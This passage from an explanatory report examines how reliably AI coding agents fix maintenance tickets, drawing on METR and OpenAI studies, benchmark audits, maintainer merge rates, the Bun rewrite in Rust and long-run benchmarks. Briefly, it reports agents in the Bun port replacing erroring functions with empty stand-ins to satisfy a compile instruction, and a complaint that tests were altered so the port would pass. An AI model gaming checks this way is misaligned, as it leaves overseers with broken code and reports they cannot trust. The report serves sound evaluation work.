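The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he reached his figure by adjusting a lower one upwards. The calculated 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the October rate for the longer tasks. If that rate had been 33 or 37 percent instead of 35, the 80% horizon would have been 24 or 10 minutes respectively, while the 50% horizon would have moved by less than ten minutes. The agents clearly got better at long tasks between March and October, but we can't tell from these two bands whether the agents became more dependable on short ones. Naam argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

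The factor of 33 depends on an extrapolated benchmark horizon. METR's own 80% estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times Naam's 16 minutes. OpenAI's researchers were probably using newer models by October, so comparing the same models would give a factor larger than 12, though nobody has measured it.

Even the smaller factor changes the plan for the billing service. The October curve gives 81 percent success on a 15-minute ticket, so the agent would fail on 4 or 5 of the 24 short tickets each month. It would also fail on about 6 of the 12 two-hour tickets and 3 of the 4 eight-hour ones. The curve for Mythos Preview had predicted 0.7, 1.8 and 1.4 failures, respectively. Many of the extra failures are tasks on which a researcher stepped in, and nobody would do that for an unattended agent.

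### Where the gap could come from

Much of the gap may come from METR's use of newcomers' times. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their own code and work ten times as fast, 16 minutes of their time could be 160 minutes of a newcomer's, which is close to METR's 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Naam accepts that there is such a difference but points out that his gaps are wider than tenfold. A full tenfold correction would still leave a factor of about three. The correction also doesn't apply to the billing service, because its estimates are already in experts' time, so the shorter horizon is the better one for such a team to plan with.

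Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, while an agent that receives every incoming ticket has no such filter. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers' choices may have changed. In September, OpenAI named technical help and monitoring among the kinds of agent work that had grown since January. Both have high success rates, so their growth could raise the average without any improvement in the agents. For example, if half the tasks are monitoring, with a 79 percent success rate, and half are serving code, with a 25 percent success rate, the average is 52 percent. If monitoring grows to 70 percent of the tasks, the average rises to 63 percent. But researchers also began delegating higher-level and longer projects, which would lower the average, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

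Some requests are impossible to complete. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, were broken. If the same share of everyday requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 70 percent of the time and would have no 80% horizon. This is a good reason to distrust 80% horizons from unscreened work. But it can't explain the whole gap, because more than 42 percent of requests would have to be impossible to lower a true success rate of 80 percent to 46 percent.

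The right correction for maintenance could be larger or smaller than for research. A fix is often easy to check because the ticket describes a fault that either persists or goes away, while a research request may have no agreed answer. But a wrong fix to a billing service sends out wrong invoices, whereas a researcher can usually discard a failed experiment. So although OpenAI's data justify lowering METR's estimate considerably, they don't show what the right number is for another company's tickets.

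### Faster progress at Anthropic

Researchers who use these agents value them highly despite the failures. Infobae reports an OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. In September OpenAI also claimed to have reached its goal of an automated research intern, defined as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction helps to explain why the claim is compatible with a horizon of 16 minutes.

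The most detailed outside evidence of rapid progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research.

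The estimate depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

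Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

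Naam's figures could still be right even if the pace has doubled. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous work. A researcher can gain a lot from an agent that fails on half its tasks if they can quickly spot and discard the failures. An unattended agent would merge some of those failures. A faster pace does make measurements go out of date sooner, since a success rate from March may be far too low by October, as it was at OpenAI.

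Users' own reports of how much agents help them are a poor substitute for measurement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the gain from output instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and his models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

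### Measuring an agent on past tickets

A team can avoid most of these corrections by testing its agent on tickets that its own developers have already solved. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test, called a shadow evaluation. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. The agents couldn't have seen the answers, and the judges knew the problems thoroughly. But the judges also knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, and they may have preferred their own approach. A team that tests its agent on solved tickets can hide from the judges who wrote each fix.

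The sample should be drawn at random from all recent tickets, not just those that somebody thinks suit an agent. It should include tickets that people closed without changing any code, because an agent that edits the code for one of these has failed. Before the first run, a developer should mark any ticket that nobody could have solved with the information available at the time. Marking tickets after the run would make it too easy to excuse failures. The team can report the success rate with and without the marked tickets.

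Developer time is harder to get. A tracker shows when a ticket opened and closed, but that span can be much longer than the work itself. Abnormal's dashboard ticket was open for seven hours, though an agent wrote the fix in under eight minutes. Asking developers to remember how long they worked isn't much more reliable. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, and METR gave reasons to doubt answers of that size. The developers should therefore log their working minutes on each new ticket for a month or two, and the test can use those tickets once they are closed.

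For each ticket, the team restores the code to its state before the fix and removes anything written later, including comments that give away the cause. The agent then works without help, using the tools and permissions it would have in normal use. A developer runs the tests that came with the original fix and compares the two fixes without knowing which is the agent's. The result is a correct outcome, a ticket handed back unsolved or a wrong change. If the agent didn't succeed, the team runs it again with a developer's help and records the number of interventions and the minutes they take, to see whether the agent is still worth using under supervision.

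The number of tickets a team needs depends on what it wants to know. When the success rate is near 50 percent, a sample of 50 tickets gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, 100 gives 10, and 400 gives 5. If the team wants to show that an agent is reliable enough to merge unattended, a run of 59 tickets without a failure is good evidence that the true success rate is above 95 percent, because an agent with a 95 percent rate would manage such a run less than 5 percent of the time.

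| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Tickets needed with no failures | Tickets needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The team can apply the same numbers to the share of tickets without a wrong change, which counts tickets the agent hands back as harmless. At 24 short tickets a month, the billing service would have 59 in about two and a half months and 299 in a little over a year. At 4 long tickets a month, even 59 would take about 15 months, and the agent would probably run on a different model by then. The company can't show high reliability on long tickets this way, so it has no basis for letting the agent merge its changes for them.

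Five runs of the same ticket give less information than one run each of five different tickets, because repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together. Each kind of work also needs its own sample. If the agent solves all 60 wording tickets in the test and 51 of 60 tax tickets, the combined rate is 92.5 percent, which describes neither kind. The wording result supports a rate above 95 percent, while the true rate for tax tickets could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 92 percent. A team with few tickets should start with one or two common kinds and keep human approval for the rest.

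For every wrong change, the developer should also note whether the ticket, the tests or the documentation contained the information the agent needed. If the agent could not have found out, for example, that the tax authority rounds each invoice line separately, a newer model may make the same mistake.

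## Finding the requirements that an issue leaves out

The tax authority's rounding rule is an example of an unspecified requirement. Developers who know a project satisfy many such requirements out of habit and ask a colleague about the rest. An agent has only the issue, the code and whatever else the team has written down. Most unspecified requirements fall into six kinds, shown here with examples from the billing service.

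| Kind | Example | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Project conventions | All amounts of money go through one shared rounding function | Neighbouring code, the contributors' guide |
| Compatibility with existing users | Customers' scripts read a field called `tax`, so renaming it breaks them | Interface documentation, support staff |
| Undocumented behaviour that others rely on | The accounting team's import works only if invoices arrive in date order, which nobody ever promised | Owners of the connected systems |
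| Performance and security limits | The month-end run must finish overnight, and error messages must not show bank details | Operations and security staff |
| Product decisions | Whether to reissue faulty invoices that customers have already paid | The product manager |
| Whether to fix the issue at all | The invoice is right and the customer misread it | Support staff, earlier tickets |

An agent can find some missing requirements by reading further. The 2,000-character limit that Milly missed was in the database. But reading won't reveal a requirement that the product manager hasn't decided on yet, which was the usual problem with the customer issues at Abnormal.

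### A fix that passes every test and is still wrong

Suppose a customer complains that an invoice for €2.97 includes €0.60 of tax, when 20 percent of €2.97 is 59.4 cents, which rounds to €0.59. The invoice has three lines of €0.99 each. The billing service calculates the tax on each line as 19.8 cents, rounds it to 20 and adds the three results.

The agent reproduces the difference and writes a test that expects €0.59. It then changes the code to add up the lines first and round once. The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The older tests pass too, because they all use invoices with a single line or prices whose tax comes to a whole number of cents.

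But if the tax authority requires rounding line by line, the original invoice was right, and the agent has introduced an error into many invoices with more than one line. The agent should have explained the rounding to the customer and left the code alone. When a customer returns goods from an older invoice, the service now recalculates the tax and refunds only €0.59 of the €0.60 the customer paid in tax. The accounting system adds up the tax on the separate lines, gets €0.60 and rejects an invoice that shows €0.59.

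Telling the agent to write more tests wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent didn't know the rounding rule and would have based the tests on the same misunderstanding.

### How often maintainers reject fixes that pass

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, scores fixes with hidden tests. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the project's own fix. The agent's fix passes if the tests for the fault now pass and the tests of other behaviour still pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these scores with the judgement of maintainers of such projects.

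METR paid four maintainers to review 296 pull requests that agents had written. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The pull requests covered 95 issues and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each pull request and gave their main reason if they wouldn't. For its main result, METR counted every pull request that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

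METR also included 47 fixes by people, all of which the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which ones they were. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, although on average they rated the 47 fixes as 90 percent of the way to being ready. Some requirements evidently vary from one maintainer to another. METR corrects for this by dividing each agent's merge rate by 68 percent, so an agent with a merge rate of 34 percent gets a score of 50.

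Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The table gives the average gap between the test score and the merge score.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All three projects, corrected | 24.2 | 2.7 |
| All three projects, uncorrected | 34.9 | 2.2 |
| scikit-learn, corrected | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx, corrected | 23.3 | 4.1 |
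| pytest, corrected | 43.1 | 5.2 |

The gap at pytest may come from the project or from its single reviewer, and the study can't separate the two.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes fell into three main groups. Some fixes didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs. Others resolved it but broke something else. The rest worked but were badly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing fixes failed to do what the issue required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models. If a team merges without review, a fix that breaks other code may harm customers the same day, while a badly written one causes the team problems later.

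METR also converted both results to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but a gap that large would matter to anyone who uses test scores to decide which tickets an agent may merge.

### What the merge study leaves open

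The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their work in response to comments, which human contributors normally do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable fixes, and expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, on old issues, and may have recognised some of the human fixes, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The human fixes for these issues averaged about 17 lines, so the study covers small repairs.

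Evidence that doesn't depend on the four people's personal judgement also supports the general finding. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that ran an automatic code analyser on language models' output and found hidden bugs and security weaknesses in code that had passed all its unit tests.

It is harder to judge whether the gap is still as wide, because the newest model METR tested dates from September 2025. Merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year and is no longer statistically significant. The blog Entropic Thoughts argued that merge rates had stopped rising, because a flat line predicted METR's later results better than a rising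 one, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129. The blog concluded from this that language models hadn't become better at programming for over a year. A handful of models with one attempt each is too little evidence for that conclusion, and the blog says nobody had measured newer models' merge rates as carefully.

Abnormal's 2026 merge rates are more recent, but they don't show whether the gap has narrowed, because the company has no hidden-test scores or human-written fixes to compare them with.

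### When the test is wrong

Tests can also require things that the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that METR used. OpenAI chose the tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the audited tasks (about 82). That is 16 percent of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

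In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One issue asked for type hints to appear in the diagrams drawn by a tool called pylint. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails before the tests have checked anything. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered work that the task description left out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults, but the benchmark describes only one of them. Agents often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

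A pass can mislead for the same reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of the Django web framework. It had learned the missing requirement in training, which it couldn't have done for a private billing service.

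OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. METR checked this by having maintainers review 31 failed fixes for 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one issue. Both results can be right, because an agent's fix may be wrong even when the test is unfair, and METR's agents included much weaker models than o3. But METR didn't pick the 31 fixes at random. If the tests wrongly rejected valid fixes more often than this sample suggests, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

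OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI found four kinds of flaw: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit requirements, descriptions that mislead, and tests that check too little to catch an incomplete fix. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Even if the leading model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to reach that score. It may have guessed the missing requirement, learned it in training, or passed a weak test with an incomplete fix.

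Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed". It also explains that when a team tests an agent on the team's past tickets, a sound fix may fail the original tests because the agent renamed a method. A developer should therefore read each failed fix before counting it against the agent. If the test checks a name or an internal detail that no user would notice, the team should correct the test and score the fix again.

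### When the old program supplies the requirements

Some jobs come with most of their requirements already written down. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Sumner used agents for one such job, translating Bun, a toolkit for running, building and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work, so his account isn't neutral.

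Up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days while Sumner supervised. He estimates the cost at $165,000 and says that three engineers would have needed about a year. Rewrites by hand often take longer than planned. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a nine-month estimate can turn into two years because the original program keeps gaining features that the new version also needs.

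An agent could find out what a piece of new code should do by reading the old code or running the old tests. There are about 60,000 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and they are written in TypeScript, so they work the same way whichever language Bun itself uses. Sumner made the remaining decisions, such as keeping the old architecture, changing as little behaviour as possible and replacing the whole program at once. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig patterns in Rust, had it write the conclusions into a guide, and tried the guide on three files before using it on all 1,448.

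Even here, an instruction left something out. Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This would have satisfied his literal request. He added a rule against such workarounds for the agents that reviewed the code, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, once every test passed on all six platforms. Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

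Some faults got past the 1.4 million checks. The Russian news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) mentions 19 known regressions, which the developers say they have fixed. The team also says the new version corrects 128 faults from the last Zig release. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays a complaint that the developers altered some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out altered tests.

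The stable release came out on 20 August, six weeks after the date Sumner had first announced. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) claim in *Bun 1.4* that the release fixes more than 2,900 issues, and Sumner (2026) adds another 166 fixes in *Bun v1.4.3* on 10 October. These totals can't show how many faults the port caused.

Just before the August release, Piirainen, a long-time user, argued against the port in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. About 4 percent of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee memory safety, and Piirainen doubts that the port delivered the promised safety. Sumner had planned to translate first and reduce the unsafe code later. Piirainen also quotes Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, who called the old code "hacks on top of hacks". Kelley had just lost a prominent user of his language, but if he is right, a faithful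 translation will have copied the hacks too.

Piirainen also reports that, after the port, Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests, and that in one month a bot account made 15,800 commits (saved changes to the code) while Sumner made 790. The agents were done with the port when the old tests passed, but the team has no similar way to decide which of 5,000 proposed changes Bun should have.

Most maintenance is more like that backlog than like the port. An agent porting code can treat the old behaviour as correct unless someone says otherwise, but an agent fixing a bug can't rely on the behaviour that the report disputes. In the rounding example, the old code contained the right answer, and the agent mistook it for the bug.

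### Instruction files

Many teams now keep a file of standing instructions for agents alongside the code, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It can list the commands that run the tests, the project's conventions and the files that an agent must leave alone. Voria and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects. Developers kept the files up to date through small edits, but the files focused on what the code should do and rarely covered requirements such as speed and security. Another study they cite, of 466 projects, found no standard structure for these files.

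The typical file covers conventions well but leaves out performance and security limits, which an agent is less likely to infer from neighbouring code. A team can add these limits with little effort, for example by writing down how long the month-end run may take and which fields must never appear in a log.

The evidence that such instructions work is mostly informal. In the Bun port, new rules quickly stopped the empty stand-ins, and another rule stopped agents from disturbing each other's unsaved work. Sumner had no comparison group, but the problems were frequent and easy to see, so the rules probably helped. Voria and colleagues plan to measure how complex agents' code is, and how much later correction it needs, after different kinds of edit to these files. Their design will find only associations, because developers often edit the file when the agent has just struggled with a difficult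 piece of work. The code that follows may be poor because the work is difficult, whatever the edit said.

A team can test its own file by running the agent on the same past tickets with and without the file. It should then remove any rule that makes no difference, because out-of-date rules can mislead an agent.

### Acceptance criteria

Acceptance criteria are the conditions that a change must meet, written down before anyone starts work on it. They suit requirements that apply to one issue only. For the rounding complaint, a developer might write:

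- The tax on an invoice equals the sum of the tax amounts on its lines.
- Invoices that the company has already issued don't change.
- A full refund returns exactly what the customer paid.

The agent's fix breaks the first and third of these, and the first would have shown that the customer's invoice was right.

OpenAI's audits suggest how to phrase such criteria. Developers had written many of the faulty tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests rejected other valid solutions. Criteria should describe what a user or a connected system can observe, and leave function names to the agent unless other code depends on them. They should also cover everything the change must do, which the description of the SymPy task did not.

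Criteria have the same weakness as tests. A developer who doesn't know about the accounting system's import won't write a criterion to protect it. The owners of connected systems can often add the missing criterion in a minute or two, and they are worth asking when a change affects invoices. An unattended change has no reviewer who might catch the omission later.

### Agents that ask or decline

An agent can also stop and ask when an issue is incomplete. To do this well, it has to distinguish details it can look up from details nobody has supplied. Agents did a similar job in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where they read the code around each suspect task, ran the tests and judged whether a developer could reasonably have worked out what the description omitted. A researcher then made the final decision. Human engineers agreed with the resulting categories of flaw in 74 percent of cases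 and marked more tasks as broken than the agents did.

That is encouraging, but the agents could see the hidden tests and other models' failed attempts, which often reveal what an issue leaves out. An agent with a new billing ticket has neither, so it will probably overlook more requirements.

An agent should ask more readily when a mistake would take longer to correct. Suppose that a developer needs 10 minutes to answer a question and that a wrong tax fix takes 5 hours to correct. If the answer would prevent the mistake, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10 in 300, or about 3 percent. For a wording change that takes 15 minutes to correct, the chance would have to be above 67 percent. The agent should therefore ask often about tax and hardly ever about wording, and the team can put that in the instruction file.

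The team can also measure this ability by taking 20 solved tickets on which a developer had to ask the reporter for something, cutting each discussion off just before the question, and mixing them with 20 tickets that were complete from the start. The agent should ask for the missing information on the first group and start work on the second without asking. Unnecessary questions matter as well as missed ones, because developers soon stop reading questions from an agent that asks about everything.

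### Automatic triage

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to score automatic triage. For the Abnormal team whose tickets mostly needed only an explanation, a program that closed every ticket would be right at least 80 percent of the time but would miss every real fault. A team should instead count how many real faults the agent dismisses and how many harmless tickets it passes on as faults. Dismissed faults are more dangerous, because nobody looks at the ticket again until another customer complains.

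OpenAI's audit shows how easy it is to leave out the first count. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks as probably broken. The agents and the researcher confirmed 200 of these (70 percent), while the human engineers confirmed 249 (87 percent). Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so they can't show how many broken tasks it missed among the other 445. A team that checks only the tickets its agent labels as faults has the same problem, so it should also reopen a random sample of the tickets that the agent closed.

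Until those counts are good, the agent can recommend closing a ticket and leave the decision to a person. Issue text may also be malicious, which is a reason to limit what a triage agent can do.

### A checklist before handing over an issue

A developer who knows the code can answer most of these questions in a few minutes. If a question has no answer, the agent can still investigate the issue and propose a change, but it shouldn't merge one.

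1. Has somebody confirmed that the behaviour is wrong, and not merely surprising to the person who reported it?
2. Does the issue give an example with the actual result, the expected result and the rule that makes the expected result correct?
3. Has the product manager made any decision that the fix depends on, such as what happens to invoices already sent?
4. Which behaviour must stay the same, and does a test cover it?
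5. Which customers, scripts or other systems use the output of this code, and have their owners seen the proposal?
6. What limits on speed, memory, privacy and access apply?
7. Does the instruction file cover the conventions for this part of the code, and is it up to date?
8. Would the acceptance criteria allow a correct fix that looks different from the one the developer has in mind?
9. What should make the agent stop and ask, and who will answer?

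## Testing an agent over a long run of changes

An issue that passes every point on this checklist can still lead to a change that causes trouble months later. Suppose a ticket asks the billing service to charge a reduced tax rate on books. One agent adds the rate to a table that every part of the service reads. Another writes a special case for books into the function that prints invoices. Both changes pass the ticket's tests. When a later ticket asks for a new kind of refund, the refund code can read the rate from the table. But if the rate is only in the invoice function, the agent has to find it and copy it, or refunds for books will be wrong.

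A benchmark of separate tasks can't show the difference between these two agents, because both would start the refund ticket from the developers' version of the code. A team's test on its own past tickets has the same problem. To see whether an agent's changes make later work harder, the evaluator has to keep those changes and start the next task from the resulting code.

An agent can score low over a long run without getting worse. If it gets 95 percent of changes right throughout, it will complete 20 in a row only 36 percent of the time, because 0.95 to the power of 20 is 0.36. Decline in the stricter sense means the twentieth change fails more often than the same change would on sound code. Three benchmarks that first appeared in March 2026 have an agent build on its own earlier changes, and they differ in how well they separate decline from the effect of a constant error rate.

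### Bringing an old version up to date

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an old version of a real Python project and asks them to make it pass the tests of a later version. On average, the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart. To build the benchmark, the researchers found 4,923 projects on GitHub with at least three years of maintenance, more than 500 stars and a set of tests. They then looked for stretches of each project's history in which its outside libraries didn't change, so that one test environment would work for both versions. After further checks, 137 stretches remained, and the researchers kept the 100 longest, which come from 68 projects.

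Two agents that run on the same model share the work. The "architect" reads the failing tests and the code and writes up to five requirements in plain language. The "programmer" changes the code to meet them. An outside program then runs the tests, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. The 71 commits and 233 days measure how far the human developers had moved the project. The agents don't replay those commits or work for that long.

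After each round, the code gets a score for how much of the gap between the two versions it has closed:

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n - n_0}{n_* - n_0} & \text{if } n \ge n_0 \\ \dfrac{n - n_0}{n_0} & \text{if } n < n_0 \end{cases}$$

Here n is the number of tests that pass now, n₀ the number that passed at the start and n* the number that pass in the developers' later version. If the starting version passes 400 tests and the later one passes 500, an agent that reaches 450 scores 0.5 and one that drops to 380 scores −0.05.

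A final score, called EvoScore, combines the N rounds and can give more weight to later ones:

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i}$$

When γ is 1, this is a plain average. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both average 0.5, but with γ at 1.5 the declining agent gets 0.47 and the improving one 0.55. Among real models, raising γ moves the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models up the ranking and the MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models down.

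EvoScore is meant to reward code that is easy to change, but it also depends on the order in which requirements get done. Most of the progress comes in the first four rounds, probably because the easy requirements get done first. An agent may stall later because its own earlier code is hard to change or because only hard requirements are left. SWE-CI can't distinguish these causes because it never tests the agent on those same requirements starting from clean code.

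The zero-regression rate, which is easier to interpret, is the share of tasks in which no test fails after having passed. Of the 20 models Chen and colleagues tested, most had a rate below 0.25 and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 0.5. State of AI's *SWE-CI Benchmark*, which covers an earlier version of the study with 18 models, gives 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates probably make agents look more prone to regressions than they would be at work, because the instructions forbid both the architect and the programmer to run any tests. In a normal setup, an agent could run the project's tests and catch some regressions before handing over its change. However, SWE-CI also makes the task easier by showing the architect every test of the later version that still fails. Few teams could give an agent such a precise list of what is missing.

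Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. That is weak evidence of decline, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

### From 20 rounds to the risk of one change

A team that approves changes one at a time needs the risk of a single change. Suppose every round carries the same risk r of breaking something, whatever happened in the rounds before. The chance of 20 clean rounds is then (1 − r)²⁰, so a zero-regression rate of 0.76 gives

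$$r = 1 - 0.76^{1/20} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percent. A rate of 0.25 gives about 6.7 percent. At 1.4 percent per change, the billing service's 40 tickets a month would cause about one regression every two months, and 58 percent of months would have none. At 6.7 percent, there would be nearly three regressions a month, and only 6 percent of months would have none.

Twenty rounds is the maximum, however, and strong models often finish sooner. If Opus 4.6 took ten rounds on average, its risk per round would be 2.7 percent. A round can also cover five requirements, which makes it bigger than most tickets.

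The assumption that rounds are independent is a larger problem, because some codebases are much easier to break than others. If three-quarters of codebases carried a risk of 0.1 percent per round and the rest carried 10 percent, the zero-regression rate over 20 rounds would be 0.77, almost the same as for Opus 4.6. But after 100 rounds, 68 percent of the codebases would still be free of regressions, compared with only 25 percent under a uniform risk of 1.4 percent. The company can't tell from an average over other people's projects which group its billing service belongs to.

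*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) shows that difficulty does cluster in this way. The two Amazon researchers gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. On the first attempt, 16 percent of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16 percent by none. If each model's failures had been independent of the others', fewer than one chain would have been expected in either group.

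Faults also make further faults more likely. In these chains, a request failed about twice as often when the code it built on was already broken. This is partly because hard requests tend to come together, so Cuadron and Gupta also tried the same requests on the developers' code, where the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower. That difference is the decline caused by the agent's earlier code rather than by harder requests.

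The constant-risk formula therefore works fairly well up to the first fault and badly after it. The models failed 3 to 6 percent of requests. Compounded over 20 requests, that predicts that 29 to 54 percent of chains will never have a fault, close to the observed 28 to 56 percent. But the agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed. For the billing service, a small risk per change is a reasonable guide to when the first regression will occur, but it understates the damage if nobody notices that regression.

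### Extending a program from nothing

In SWE-CI, people had already made the main design decisions before the agent started work. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *SlopCodeBench* that an agent should have to build on its own design decisions, so their agents begin with an empty folder. They wrote 36 programming problems by hand and divided each into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in all. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code.

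In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built its first version around features specific to Python has to rewrite much of it twice. The specifications describe only what a user can observe, so the agent chooses its own design.

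The agents never see the tests. A checkpoint counts as solved only if every test passes, including those from all earlier checkpoints. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8 percent of checkpoints on this strict measure, and no model solved a whole problem. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT-5.5 solved 28.1 percent. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8 percent of checkpoints. Much of the difference between 28.1 and 66.8 percent comes from error handling and unusual inputs, so the strict score partly measures how well agents infer requirements that the specification leaves out.

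Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code in two ways. One is verbosity, the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program. A typical pattern is a loop that searches for the smallest number when the language has a built-in function for it.

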